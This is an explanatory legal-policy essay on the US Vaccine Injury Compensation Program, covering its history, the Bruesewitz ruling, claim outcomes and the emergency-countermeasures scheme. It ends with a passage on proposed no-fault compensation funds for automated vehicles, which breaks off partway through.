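# The US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program as a Model for AI Harm Liability

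## Why did Congress shield vaccine makers from lawsuits, and what did it ask in return?

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) is a US federal scheme that pays people injured by certain vaccines. Congress created it through the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 (the Vaccine Act), after several companies had stopped making childhood vaccines and blamed lawsuits. The program took most vaccine cases out of the ordinary courts, and legal scholars have since used it as a template for compensation funds in other fields, including automated vehicles and AI.

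Americans injured by a product ordinarily turn to tort law, which is mostly state law and lets people sue whoever injured them for money. Some tort claims require proof of carelessness. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care, but a plaintiff in a product case usually still has to show a defect. The defect can be an error in making one unit, a missing warning, or a flaw in the design of the whole product line, called a design defect. No-fault compensation pays for an injury without proof of carelessness or a defect. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims.

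Under the 1986 Act, a person with a vaccine injury first files a claim with the program. Specialized officers of a federal court decide the case without asking who was at fault, and a tax on each dose pays for any award. In return, the Act shields manufacturers by limiting the lawsuits that claimants can bring afterwards. The Act also imposes safety duties covering injury reports, information for patients, manufacturers' records and the development of safer vaccines.

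### The DTP crisis

Vaccine side effects drew little attention in the United States before the 1970s. Engstrom (2015), in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, traces the change to three events. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Anita Reyes, who had contracted polio as an infant shortly after receiving Wyeth's polio vaccine. The court held that Wyeth should have warned her or her parents directly, and it suggested that the maker should bear such losses as a foreseeable cost of business. In 1976 some 45 million Americans were vaccinated against a flu epidemic that never came. A small proportion developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and about 1,600 lawsuits followed. In 1982 a television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, showed convulsing children and blamed the pertussis (whooping cough) component of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis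 (DTP) vaccine.

Plaintiffs filed 24 vaccine-injury suits in 1980 and 144 in 1985, according to Engstrom. Lederle Laboratories alone faced 100 new suits over its DTP vaccine in 1985, more than in the previous three years combined. The wholesale price of DTP rose by over 6,000% between 1970 and 1987. Wyeth stopped making its whooping cough vaccine in June 1984, and Connaught Laboratories announced six months later that it would do the same. That December, the Centers for Disease Control asked doctors to postpone booster shots for older children so that infants would have enough vaccine. By 1986 the number of DTP makers had fallen from eight to two.

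The Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the leading case on the Act, reports nine suits against DTP makers from 1978 to 1981, more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and the withdrawal of two of the three domestic manufacturers. Both these figures and Engstrom's show suits rising steeply from almost none, but they conflict because the Court counts more suits over DTP alone than Engstrom reports for all vaccines.

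It is harder to tell whether the companies' fear matched their exposure. Lederle's president told Congress in 1984 that the sums sought in DTP suits came to 200 times the company's annual DTP sales, but many of the plaintiffs lost. Some plaintiffs' lawyers accused the industry of cutting production to blackmail Congress into protecting it. Engstrom finds it difficult to rule out that manufacturers exaggerated their plight and arranged the price rises and shortages to pressure Congress. Connaught, for example, resumed distribution in April 1985. The market had also begun to shrink well before the DTP suits, though earlier litigation may still have been a cause. *A Proposal for a Federal AIDS Immunization Policy* (Polizzi, 1994) reports that more than half of US vaccine manufacturers left production between 1968 and 1977, and connects those exits to an earlier run of large damage awards.

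Genetic evidence that Congress did not have in 1986 later cast doubt on whether the vaccine had caused some of the injuries. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Neurology* on 14 patients with alleged vaccine encephalopathy, a brain disorder with seizures that began soon after vaccination. Eleven had mutations in SCN1A, a gene that helps nerve cells control their electrical signals and that doctors associate with severe childhood epilepsy. In all nine cases where the researchers could test the parents, the child had not inherited the mutation. A study of 14 patients cannot establish the cause of every DTP claim, and a fever after vaccination may still have set off a first seizure in a child who was going to develop the disease anyway. But for the patients with mutations, the genetic defect explains the lasting disability much better than the vaccine does.

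Families were unhappy with the courts too. Parents often could not identify which company had made a dose. Even when they could, they had to prove, sometimes after years of litigation, that the vaccine was defective and had caused the injury.

### Why the public owed compensation

The moral case for a public scheme starts from the fact that vaccination protects people other than the recipient. A vaccine prevents outbreaks only if a large share of the population takes it, so states commonly require several vaccines for school attendance. A child who suffers a rare injury from a vaccine has been harmed by something done partly for the sake of others, often under legal compulsion. It seems unfair to leave one family to bear that burden alone, or to compensate them only if they can find a careless company. Senator Paula Hawkins told a 1984 hearing that such children "deserve simple justice quickly".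 Some parents were already declining vaccination, and public health officials also feared that stories of uncompensated injury would lead more to do so.

A government can pay injured children and still let them sue, and by 1986 several countries, including Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, already made payments of some kind. The argument for the liability shield was that it would protect the vaccine supply. Many childhood vaccines had only one or two makers, and Congress feared that losing a single company could bring back preventable disease. Someone can therefore accept the case for compensation while doubting the case for the shield.

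### What the shield does

A claimant who wants more than $1,000 from a manufacturer must go through the program first. After the vaccine court's judgment, the claimant may accept it and give up the right to sue, or reject it and sue the manufacturer. State law governs the later suit, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* explains, and the deadline for filing that suit is paused while the vaccine court considers the claim.

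Federal law then limits the grounds on which a plaintiff can win. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility*, a manufacturer owes no damages for an injury from "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper directions and warnings. Courts presume that a company's warnings were proper if it complied with federal drug law in all material respects. The plaintiff can defeat the presumption only by showing that the company committed fraud during the approval process, that it intentionally and wrongfully withheld information, or, by clear and convincing evidence, that it failed to take due care. A manufacturer is also not liable merely because it did not warn the patient or the parents directly. This removes, for vaccines, the duty that the *Reyes* court had imposed. The same section forbids states from prohibiting lawsuits that the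 Act leaves open.

The U.S. Code's *Trial* (2016) section splits a lawsuit against a vaccine maker into three stages, for liability, ordinary damages and punitive damages (extra sums meant to punish). A company that followed the federal rules does not owe punitive damages unless it committed fraud, intentionally withheld safety information or broke another law in a way related to the injury. Neither side may use the program's findings as evidence, so a plaintiff who lost in the vaccine court, or won there and rejected the money, starts over.

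In practice, few claimants go on to sue. Justice Department records, which opinions on both sides of *Bruesewitz* cite, show that 99.8% of successful claimants accepted their awards. Losing claimants have more reason to sue, but the dissent, citing a medical textbook, says that virtually all of them accept the result too. *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury* (Apolinsky and Van Detta, 2010) concludes that Congress's vaccine schemes give manufacturers "virtual immunity". That immunity still had one large gap at the time, because courts disagreed about whether the Act allowed suits over a vaccine's design.

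### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. Her seizures began within 24 hours, and she had more than 100 over the next month. Doctors eventually diagnosed residual seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents filed a petition with the program in 1995. A special master, one of the officers who decide vaccine claims, denied it, though the family's lawyers received $126,800 in fees and costs. The parents rejected the judgment and in 2005 sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, in a Pennsylvania state court, alleging that the vaccine's design was defective. Wyeth moved the case to federal court, which ruled that the Vaccine Act preempted the claim, and an appeals court agreed.

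The parents and Wyeth disagreed about the meaning of "unavoidable". The parents argued that whether a side effect was unavoidable depended on the case. In their reading, the company might be liable if a feasible alternative design could have prevented the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost or usefulness. Wyeth argued that the word covered every side effect of a vaccine that the company had made and labeled correctly, whatever other designs existed.

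The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Wyeth in February 2011 by six votes to two, with Justice Elena Kagan taking no part. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that one can always avoid a side effect by using a different vaccine without the harmful element. If that possibility counted, no side effect would be unavoidable and the word "unavoidable" would be meaningless, so the statute must take the vaccine's design as given. Scalia added that product law has three familiar grounds of liability (manufacture, warnings and design) and that Congress mentioned only the first two, which looks deliberate. He also thought the bargain supported this reading, since taxing vaccines while leaving companies exposed to design suits, the most speculative kind, "would hardly coax manufacturers back into the market".

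Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented. Sotomayor pointed out that a vaccine usually works because it contains a killed or weakened germ, so removing the "harmful element" may leave nothing that protects anyone. She argued that some side effects are therefore unavoidable and others are not, and that the word "if" in the statute implies this distinction. She also showed that the majority's reading makes 13 words of the provision redundant. Scalia conceded this but replied that the dissent's reading made other words redundant. The dissent took the meaning of "unavoidable" from comment k, a passage about "unavoidably unsafe" products in an influential summary of American tort law. A 1986 House committee report had endorsed comment k's principle, and a 1987 report had stated that Congress left the question of avoidability to the courts. The majority answered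 that courts in 1986 disagreed about what comment k required, and that a report written after the vote could not have influenced it.

Sotomayor's larger objection in her dissent was that the ruling left "a regulatory vacuum" in which nobody makes sure that manufacturers keep their vaccine designs up to date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews whether each vaccine that companies submit is safe and effective, but not whether a better one was possible. Federal law places no duty on manufacturers to improve a licensed vaccine. Competition does not ensure improvement either, because most childhood vaccines have only one or two makers. Design suits had threatened manufacturers with a penalty for outdated designs, while the Act's federal programs offered only rewards for better ones.

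The majority replied that the Act provides other ways to improve vaccine designs: a federal duty to promote safer vaccines, a National Vaccine Program to set research priorities, mandatory reporting of side effects, and the FDA's power to revoke a license. It also found the dissent's test too vague for courts to apply, because nobody could say how much more an alternative could cost, or how much less protection it could offer, and still be feasible. The dissent doubted that the FDA and the National Vaccine Program could spur enough innovation alone, a doubt Scalia called "probably questionable, but surely beside the point".

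Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, thought the text was a close call and relied more on the law's purpose. He reasoned that families sue mostly after the program has rejected their claims, often because its experts found that the vaccine did not cause the injury. Design suits would therefore let juries second-guess specialists in the cases where they were most likely to disagree. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the main pediatric and public health organizations also wanted the suits barred. Sotomayor countered that decades of design suits over prescription drugs had not produced drug shortages.

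The two sides' arguments about the Act's wording are nearly equal in strength. The dissent has the stronger policy argument on one narrow point, that no agency was responsible for checking whether a safer vaccine design was feasible. Whether that matters depends on how well the Act's substitutes for lawsuits work.

### The safety duties

The most ambitious substitute binds only the government. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 300aa–27*, the Secretary of HHS must promote childhood vaccines that cause fewer and less serious adverse reactions than those on the market in December 1987. The Secretary must also use the department's powers over licensing, testing, labeling, recalls and research to reduce risk. The section sets no target, and no deadline for any particular vaccine. Since 1989 it has required a task force of the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the FDA and the Centers for Disease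 Control to recommend how to carry out the mandate. The Secretary had to report to two committees of Congress by December 1989 and periodically after that.

Manufacturers' own duties are mainly paperwork. The U.S. Code's *§ 300aa–28* requires them to keep a history of every batch, including any significant problems, and to report within 24 hours a safety test that points to a substantial public health hazard. The penalty clause does not cover simple neglect, but a company that intentionally destroys, falsifies or conceals these records faces a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per occurrence, or a $50,000 fine or a year in prison for those responsible.

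Manufacturers, doctors and clinics must all report vaccine injuries. The U.S. Code's *Recording and reporting of information* requires them to tell the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) about any event on the Injury Table, the official list of recognized vaccine injuries, that occurs within seven days of vaccination or a longer period set by the Table. They must also report reactions that the package insert lists as reasons not to give the vaccine. Whoever gives the shot must record the date, the manufacturer and the lot number. This section of the Code sets no penalty for failing to report. HHS has tracked adverse events through a national surveillance program since 1990, according to Fierce Pharma's *HHS revives '90s task force designed to improve safety of childhood vaccines*.

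Tort law puts some indirect pressure on manufacturers. A manufacturer that intentionally withholds safety information after approval loses its protection from punitive damages and the presumption that its warnings were proper. That threat matters only if someone sues, and the shield and the program together ensure that hardly anyone does.

The Secretary writes information statements for patients, and providers must hand one over before each covered vaccination. The original law listed ten items for these statements, including early warning signs and the groups at higher risk. Since 1993 the U.S. Code has required concise descriptions of the vaccine's benefits and risks, a notice that the compensation program exists, and any other information the Secretary finds relevant. Here too, the text specifies no penalty for a provider who doesn't hand over the statement.

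Congress took the unusual step of letting any person sue the Secretary in federal court for failing to perform a duty under the program. Plaintiffs must give 60 days' notice before suing and can recover legal costs if they substantially prevail. This clause relies on private lawsuits for enforcement, but few people sued for most of the Act's history.

HHS has a poor record on the parts of the safer-vaccines mandate that outsiders can check. In a 2018 freedom-of-information case brought by the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group, HHS acknowledged that its searches had found none of the reports the Secretary owed Congress. The failed search does not prove that no Secretary ever sent one, but a regular series of reports would have been hard to lose. HHS had also disbanded the task force in 1998, according to *HHS Reinstates Task Force on Childhood Vaccine Safety Amid Rising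 Exemptions* (Abene, 2025). The missing reports are a failure of accountability to Congress, but they do not by themselves show that the department neglected vaccine safety, which it also pursued through licensing and surveillance.

Anti-vaccine activists funded a lawsuit in May 2025 to reconvene the task force, as the Washington Post's *HHS revives child vaccine safety panel sought by anti-vaccine activists* (2025) reported. That August, HHS (2025) announced its reinstatement under Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of the childhood vaccine schedule. The pediatrician David Higgins objected that the revival implied nobody had been looking at vaccine safety, when researchers evaluate vaccines more than any other medical product. The task force was to send its first formal report to Congress within two years. In August 2026, HHS's *Request for Information* (2026), issued in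 support of the task force, asked for comments on the categories of federal vaccine recommendations and on a presumption in favor of individual autonomy and religious freedom. Those topics are only loosely related to the statute's goal of vaccines that cause fewer adverse reactions.

The best evidence that vaccine designs can still improve under a shield is the replacement of DTP. The old vaccine contained whole killed pertussis bacteria. Newer "acellular" vaccines contain only purified parts of the bacterium and cause fewer fevers and local reactions. US regulators licensed them for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and Wyeth stopped making Lederle's whole-cell product in 1998. But it is hard to credit the Vaccine Act with the change, since Japan had adopted acellular vaccines in 1981, five years before Congress acted. The switch doesn't test the dissent's fear either, because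 manufacturers in the 1990s could not be sure they were immune from design suits. The law was still unsettled in 2008, when the Georgia Supreme Court read the Act as allowing some of those suits. The new vaccine's protection against whooping cough also fades faster, a drawback that a jury would have missed if it asked only which design caused fewer reactions.

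## How does a vaccine injury claim work, and how well has the program served injured people?

A claim starts when an injured person, or an injured child's parents, files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. Suppose a toddler has a sudden, severe allergic reaction (anaphylaxis) an hour after a measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) shot, and loss of oxygen damages the child's brain. The parents have three years from the first symptom to file. They must show that the effects lasted more than six months, led to surgery in a hospital or ended in death. Rizek (2025) notes in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* that most cases of anaphylaxis leave no lasting harm, so most do not qualify.

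The petition names the HHS Secretary as the respondent, the equivalent of a defendant, and the manufacturer takes no part. A medical expert at HHS reviews the records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the Secretary. If HHS and the Justice Department lawyers agree that the claim meets the criteria, they concede it and only the amount remains to be decided. Otherwise the two sides negotiate a settlement or argue the case before a special master.

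The law allows up to eight special masters, who hear only vaccine cases. The court's judges appoint them to renewable four-year terms. They sit without a jury and can question witnesses and demand documents themselves, and neither side has an automatic right to cross-examine. Congress also urged them to hire neutral medical experts, but they seldom do, according to Engstrom, so most contested cases still depend on competing testimony from each side's experts.

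The losing side can ask a judge of the Court of Federal Claims to review the decision, then appeal to the Federal Circuit, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Reviewing judges defer to the special master on the facts. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) lists 51 petitioners' appeals that the Court of Federal Claims had recently decided. The judges sent seven back for reconsideration of whether the petitioner deserved compensation. A dissatisfied petitioner also keeps a narrow right to sue the manufacturer.

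### Proving that the vaccine did it

The parents in this example have a strong case because anaphylaxis within four hours of an MMR shot is on the Injury Table. If their records show the diagnosis and the timing, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury, and the government can defeat that presumption only by proving another cause. The Table covers 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026).

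Anyone with a different injury, or with symptoms that began too late, has an off-Table claim and must prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused the harm. The leading case is *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2005. Margaret Althen had developed inflammation of the optic nerve and brain after a tetanus shot. A special master turned her down, partly because she had no published research linking the vaccine to her illness. The appeals court held that the Vaccine Act does not require any. It set a test with three parts:

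1. a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury;
2. a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for this particular injury;
3. an interval between the shot and the injury that fits the theory.

Althen won on the theory that the vaccine had set off an immune reaction against her own nervous system, and her symptoms appeared when such a reaction would be expected. The court reasoned that scientists often cannot trace how a vaccine affects one person's body, and that Congress wanted close cases decided in favor of the injured. An award under *Althen* is therefore weaker evidence of causation than a scientific finding. Petitioners still need an expert who can defend their theory, and the government usually brings its own expert to dispute it.

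### What the program pays

Successful petitioners receive medical and rehabilitation costs with no overall cap, plus lost earnings. The program pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and a flat $250,000 for a death. Congress set both amounts in 1986 and has never adjusted them for inflation, so they have lost about two-thirds of their value.

The money comes from the Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund, which is funded by a tax of $0.75 for each disease a dose prevents. The tax is $2.25 on an MMR shot and $0.75 on a flu shot. In fiscal 2025 the fund took in $131 million from the tax and $169 million in interest, KFF reports, and had $314 million in expenses. By Rizek's figures, it held about $4.7 billion at the end of November 2025, so a lack of money does not explain why the 1986 limits have not changed.

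The fund also pays petitioners' lawyers by the hour, even when they lose, if they brought the claim in good faith and it had a reasonable basis. Lawyers may not take a share of the award. This helps people whose claims are too small or too uncertain for a lawyer paid only from the award, but it also gives lawyers less reason to turn away weak cases. Legal fees and costs rose from about 9% of the program's payouts in fiscal 2016 to about 31% in fiscal 2025, based on payment figures in *Data & Statistics* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the HHS agency that runs the program. The dollar amount of fees more than doubled over that period, while total awards to the injured fell by more than a third.

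### Who gets compensation

By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions since the program opened in 1988. The program had found 13,310 of them compensable and dismissed 13,360. HRSA puts total compensation at about $5.6 billion, including about $5 billion for the injured and about $650 million for their lawyers.

The even split understates a new petitioner's chances, because the dismissals include thousands of failed autism claims. Of the 14,970 petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that have been decided, 11,050 (74%) ended in compensation. Pearlman reports 85% for June 2024 to November 2025. The success rate has improved, but by less than KFF's comparison of 28% in fiscal 2006–2015 with 77% in fiscal 2016–2025 suggests. Most of the autism dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, and without those two years the earlier rate is about 49% on HRSA's figures.

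Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines from 2006 to 2024. The program compensated about two petitions per million doses, although the text above HRSA's table gives the figure as one. Neither number is a rate of injury, because some injured people never file and some of those who win were not injured by a vaccine. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which HHS has not accepted that the vaccine caused the harm. Of the 11,050 successful petitions, HHS conceded 4,010 and settled 6,506, and the other 534 won through a decision by a special master or judge.

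### Engstrom's critique

Congress promised families speed and certainty in exchange for their right to sue, and Engstrom argues that the program delivered neither. The law gives special masters 240 days to decide a case, not counting time when the case is on hold. They met that deadline for fewer than 5% of petitions. Claims filed from 1999 to early 2014 took about five and a half years on average, compared with a little over two years for ordinary injury suits that went to judgment. The Kolakowskis, whose baby died five days after a hepatitis B shot, filed a claim in August 1999. They waited until November 2010 for a 130-page ruling that denied it.

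The five-and-a-half-year average covers about 8,800 resolved claims, and probably more than half of them were autism petitions that waited for test cases. Engstrom acknowledges that claims filed since 2009 had averaged about 1.6 years, but warns that this figure could rise as slower cases finished. It has since risen, and HRSA now gives an average of two to three years. Pearlman reports a median of about two years and two months for recent settlements, with the slowest taking ten years. This looks about the same as Engstrom's figure for ordinary suits, though Rizek describes it as faster than other injury litigation.

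To assess the program's consistency, Engstrom relies on a 1999 study of 786 published decisions. Among special masters who had decided more than 50 claims, petitioners' success rates ranged from 32.8% to 65.8%, even though the court usually assigns cases at random. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. But the study is 27 years old, and special masters now decide few of the winning cases. Their differences therefore matter mainly through settlements, which lawyers negotiate based on how they expect the special master to rule.

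Engstrom traces much of the delay to changes in the Table. About 74% of petitions before 1995 claimed a Table injury, and special masters decided these fairly quickly. In 1995 and 1997 HHS added more injuries than it removed, but it removed the ones petitioners used most. One was residual seizure disorder after the DTP vaccine, which came off the Table a month before Hannah Bruesewitz's parents filed a claim for it. The share of Table claims fell to 55% by 1999 and later to about 2%. Parents felt the government had broken its side of the bargain. Later genetic evidence on DTP suggests HHS was largely right about the science, so claims had probably moved quickly under the old Table partly because the program paid for many injuries the vaccine had not caused.

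The Table has since become useful again for some claims. In 2017 HHS added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections and, for flu vaccines, Guillain-Barré syndrome. Of the 11,050 successful petitions, 8,289 listed a flu vaccine first, and adults now file 94% of new petitions. The average award fell from about $616,000 in fiscal 1995 to about $138,000 in fiscal 2025, according to HRSA. KFF attributes the drop largely to milder injuries, such as shoulder injuries. Easier cases therefore explain much of the program's higher success rate and shorter waits, so these improvements are weak evidence that a child with a disputed brain injury gets a quicker or more predictable answer than in the 1990s.

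Speed was only one of the benefits claimants were meant to get in exchange for giving up their lawsuits. *Vaccine injury compensation program* (Reiss, 2026) describes how the program's procedures differ from those of a civil court, mostly in the claimant's favor. Unlike most families who sued in the 1980s, a petitioner does not have to prove a defect or identify the manufacturer, can win without published studies, and pays no lawyer. Engstrom's evidence shows that the program fell well short of what Congress promised, but it does not show that injured people would do better in court.

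### The autism cases

Starting around 2001, families filed petitions claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism. In 2002 the chief special master grouped the petitions into the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, which grew to include more than 5,000. The court let the families' lawyers present their best evidence in six test cases instead of hearing every petition. Three special masters heard the test cases, three on each of two theories of how vaccines might cause autism.

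The first theory was that thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, weakened infants' immune systems, allowing measles virus from the MMR vaccine to survive in the gut, reach the brain and cause autism. The evidence came largely from a laboratory that reported finding measles virus in the children's tissue. Government experts showed that the laboratory's methods were unreliable and that contamination could explain its results. Large population studies had also found no link between MMR and autism. In February 2009 the special masters rejected the claims of Michelle Cedillo, Yates Hazlehurst and Colten Snyder, and the judges who heard their appeals agreed.

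The second theory was that thimerosal alone caused autism, because its mercury inflamed the brain. Population studies contradicted this too. The families' experts answered that the harm was limited to a form of autism in which children lose skills they once had, and that this group was too small for the studies to detect an effect. The special masters found no good evidence that mercury caused this form either, and in March 2010 they rejected all three test cases.

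The remaining petitions then failed. The program dismissed 4,342 petitions of all kinds in fiscal 2011 and 2012, up from 589 in the previous two years. HHS did concede the well-known claim of Hannah Poling, whose brain disorder included features of autism. It accepted that vaccines had aggravated an underlying disorder of her mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy. The concession concerned one rare condition and gave the other families no general theory to use.

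The proceeding reached a sound answer. Three special masters, working separately under a test that favors claimants, came to the same conclusion. Thousands of families did not each need a trial, but the proceeding took eight years. Removing the question of fault saves a great deal of work when the cause of an injury is clear, but when the whole dispute is about the cause, the parties still need experts, studies and long hearings. Engstrom finds the same pattern in workers' compensation, where, in an older study, about 10% of accident claims went to a formal hearing, compared with 63% of occupational disease claims.

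The program also did not keep the dispute out of ordinary courts, where families filed at least 350 lawsuits and 11 proposed class actions. Many argued that thimerosal was a contaminant and so fell outside the Vaccine Act. Congress passed a clarification against these suits in 2002 but repealed it a few months later. In 2006 a federal appeals court allowed suits against thimerosal's makers because they did not count as vaccine manufacturers. A request for relief from the old judgment in the Hazlehurst case was still before the Federal Circuit in late 2025.

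### The program for emergencies

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a different scheme that is much harsher for injured people. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the HHS Secretary protect the makers of emergency products from almost all lawsuits, with an exception for willful misconduct. People with serious injuries apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP).

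A CICP applicant must file within one year of receiving the product, even if the injury appears later. Unless HHS has published an injury table for that product, the applicant must show by "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the harm. The *Althen* standard does not apply. HHS staff decide claims and reconsider them on request, and no court can review the result. The program does not cover legal fees or damages for pain and suffering. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation* adds that applicants must generally try to collect from health insurers and other payers first.

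By June 2026 the CICP had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 (1.9%) eligible and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Another 6,756 claims were awaiting a decision. Strict standards of proof explain only part of the low success rate. Of the 7,855 denials, 3,081 were for missing medical records and 2,673 for late filing, and a longer deadline and a paid lawyer would probably have prevented many of those. But proof was also a real obstacle, since only about 8% of the roughly 1,800 claims that HHS accepted or rejected on the medical evidence succeeded.

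The CICP and the VICP aren't exactly comparable, since COVID-19 vaccines reached hundreds of millions of people amid intense publicity and drew many doubtful claims. But both programs shield manufacturers from liability, and the CICP gives injured people far less in return.

### Who controls the Table

The HHS Secretary can change the VICP's Table by regulation, and the 1995 changes show how much depends on that power. The Vaccine Act slows such changes by requiring HHS to consult a nine-member commission of health professionals, lawyers and members of the public, give it at least 90 days to respond, and then take public comments for 180 days. Adding shoulder injuries took about two years from proposal to final rule.

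Despite those steps, the first Trump administration finalized a rule in January 2021 that removed shoulder injuries. It argued that the Act covers harm from vaccines, not from poor injection technique. The new administration delayed the rule, proposed in March to rescind it (HHS, 2021), and rescinded it before it took effect, although the medical evidence had hardly changed in those few months.

Secretary Kennedy has called the VICP "a morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it, though KFF notes that he gave no evidence for the charge. He can also affect the program indirectly through vaccine recommendations, since a vaccine can enter the program only if it is federally recommended for routine use in children or pregnant women and taxed by Congress. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control dropped its universal recommendations for several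 childhood vaccines, including those for flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A. A federal court suspended the new schedule on March 16, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) examined how the schedule could affect the compensation program if it took effect. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reported that in October Kennedy began a department-wide effort, centered on a new government clinic, to document health problems after vaccination.

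A Secretary could do as much damage by expanding the Table as by shrinking it. When HHS adds an injury, the Act gives people two years to file claims for injuries from the previous eight years. If the Secretary listed a common condition such as autism and 5,000 families each won $1 million, the $5 billion in awards would exceed the Trust Fund's balance. Each award would also appear to confirm a link to vaccines that the science does not support.

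The CICP has fewer safeguards because the law doesn't require an advisory commission or public comment before the Secretary changes what the program covers. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* described HHS's plans to list injuries that it would presume COVID-19 vaccines had caused. HHS expected to propose the rule in November 2026 and take comments until early 2027, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The list could help some of the 6,745 people whose COVID-19 claims were pending in June, but if HHS drafts it carelessly, the program would pay for unrelated illnesses and give official backing to false claims about the vaccines.

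Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, proposed another approach in July 2026. Their bill would let people with COVID-19 vaccine claims use the VICP, require at least ten special masters, raise the tax and the damage limits, and extend the filing deadline from three years to five, according to *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026), from Doggett's office. It would also give HHS six months instead of two years to add a newly recommended vaccine or injury to the Table. Updates would be faster, but the Secretary would still control the Table, and it would be tied more closely to federal vaccine recommendations that the Secretary has already tried to rewrite.

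## What compensation funds have been proposed for automated vehicles, robots and AI?

Since 2017, legislators and legal scholars have proposed several funds to pay people injured by automated machines. Only some are modeled on the VICP. Others are based on workers' compensation, bank deposit guarantees or car insurance. The proposals differ on who should pay and whether injured people should keep the right to sue.

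### Crashes without a driver

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) sets out the most detailed plan. Under its proposed system, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), the makers of highly automated vehicles would pay for nearly all injuries that arise from the vehicles' operation. Abraham and Rabin model MER on workers' compensation, in which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and workers generally cannot sue them. They mention the VICP only in footnotes, as a warning about boundary disputes and hearings that turn adversarial.

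MER would cover vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 of the scale engineers use to rate automation, which runs from 0 to 5. A Level 3 car drives itself some of the time, but a person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over, but it drives itself only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a human driver could.

In American law, liability for a crash mostly depends on whether a driver was careless. When nobody is driving, victims usually have to sue the manufacturer over a defect. Abraham and Rabin think existing law is adequate for Level 3, where a takeover alarm that fails to sound is a simple manufacturing defect. At Levels 4 and 5, most disputes would concern design. A cyclist hit by a car that failed to detect him against a bright sky would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have detected him. Experts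 would argue over software that may be a trade secret, keeps changing as it learns, and may be so similar across brands that there is little to compare it with.

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld would keep defect law but protect a manufacturer if its cars prove at least twice as safe as conventional ones in testing and it warns buyers of the remaining risks. Abraham and Rabin find this too lenient because automation was forecast to cut crashes by 80–90%, so almost any such car would pass. Product law has also never judged a design by comparing it with an obsolete one, so an MRI machine can be defective even if it is twice as safe as the X-ray machine it replaced.

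MER would begin when a quarter of registered US vehicles, or roughly 70 million, are at Level 4 or 5. Abraham and Rabin call the figure a placeholder. They would keep ordinary tort law until then, because they think a separate regime for a few new vehicles would be unfair and premature. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, but the country is still far from the threshold.

The fund would cover bodily injuries to passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, but not property damage. It would pay medical costs without a cap, apart from small co-payments, and up to $1 million in lost wages, indexed to inflation. People with specified lasting injuries would get up to $500,000 more, and the heirs of someone killed would get up to $1 million. These limits are much higher than the VICP's.

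Manufacturers would at first contribute according to market share. Once the fund had enough data, it would charge each company according to the number and severity of the injuries its vehicles caused. The vaccine tax isn't adjusted this way, so manufacturers pay the same per dose whatever their safety record. MER adds no separate safety duties. Abraham and Rabin rely on the levy to reward safer designs, and suggest telling buyers about each model's safety record and past charges.

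In return, victims could not sue the manufacturer or its suppliers, even over failed brakes. They could still seek punitive damages for egregious wrongdoing where state law allows them, and could sue outsiders such as hackers, vandals or highway authorities.

Suppose a Level 4 car turning in the rain hits a cyclist and shatters her leg. She has $200,000 in hospital bills, misses two years of work at $60,000 a year, and never regains full use of the leg. She files a claim with the car owner's insurer, which forwards it to the fund. She does not have to explain why the car failed to detect her. If her co-payment is $1,000 and the schedule sets $150,000 for her lasting injury, she receives $469,000. Her health insurer can reclaim anything it has already paid from that amount. The payout counts toward a later levy on the manufacturer. If the fund rejects the claim, an administrative judge reviews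 it, usually on the documents alone.

If the owner had neglected a software update, the fund could refuse to pay her by proving that this negligence caused the crash, and she would have to sue the owner. This exception brings back the dispute over fault that MER is supposed to avoid, and it penalizes someone who had no control over the car's maintenance.

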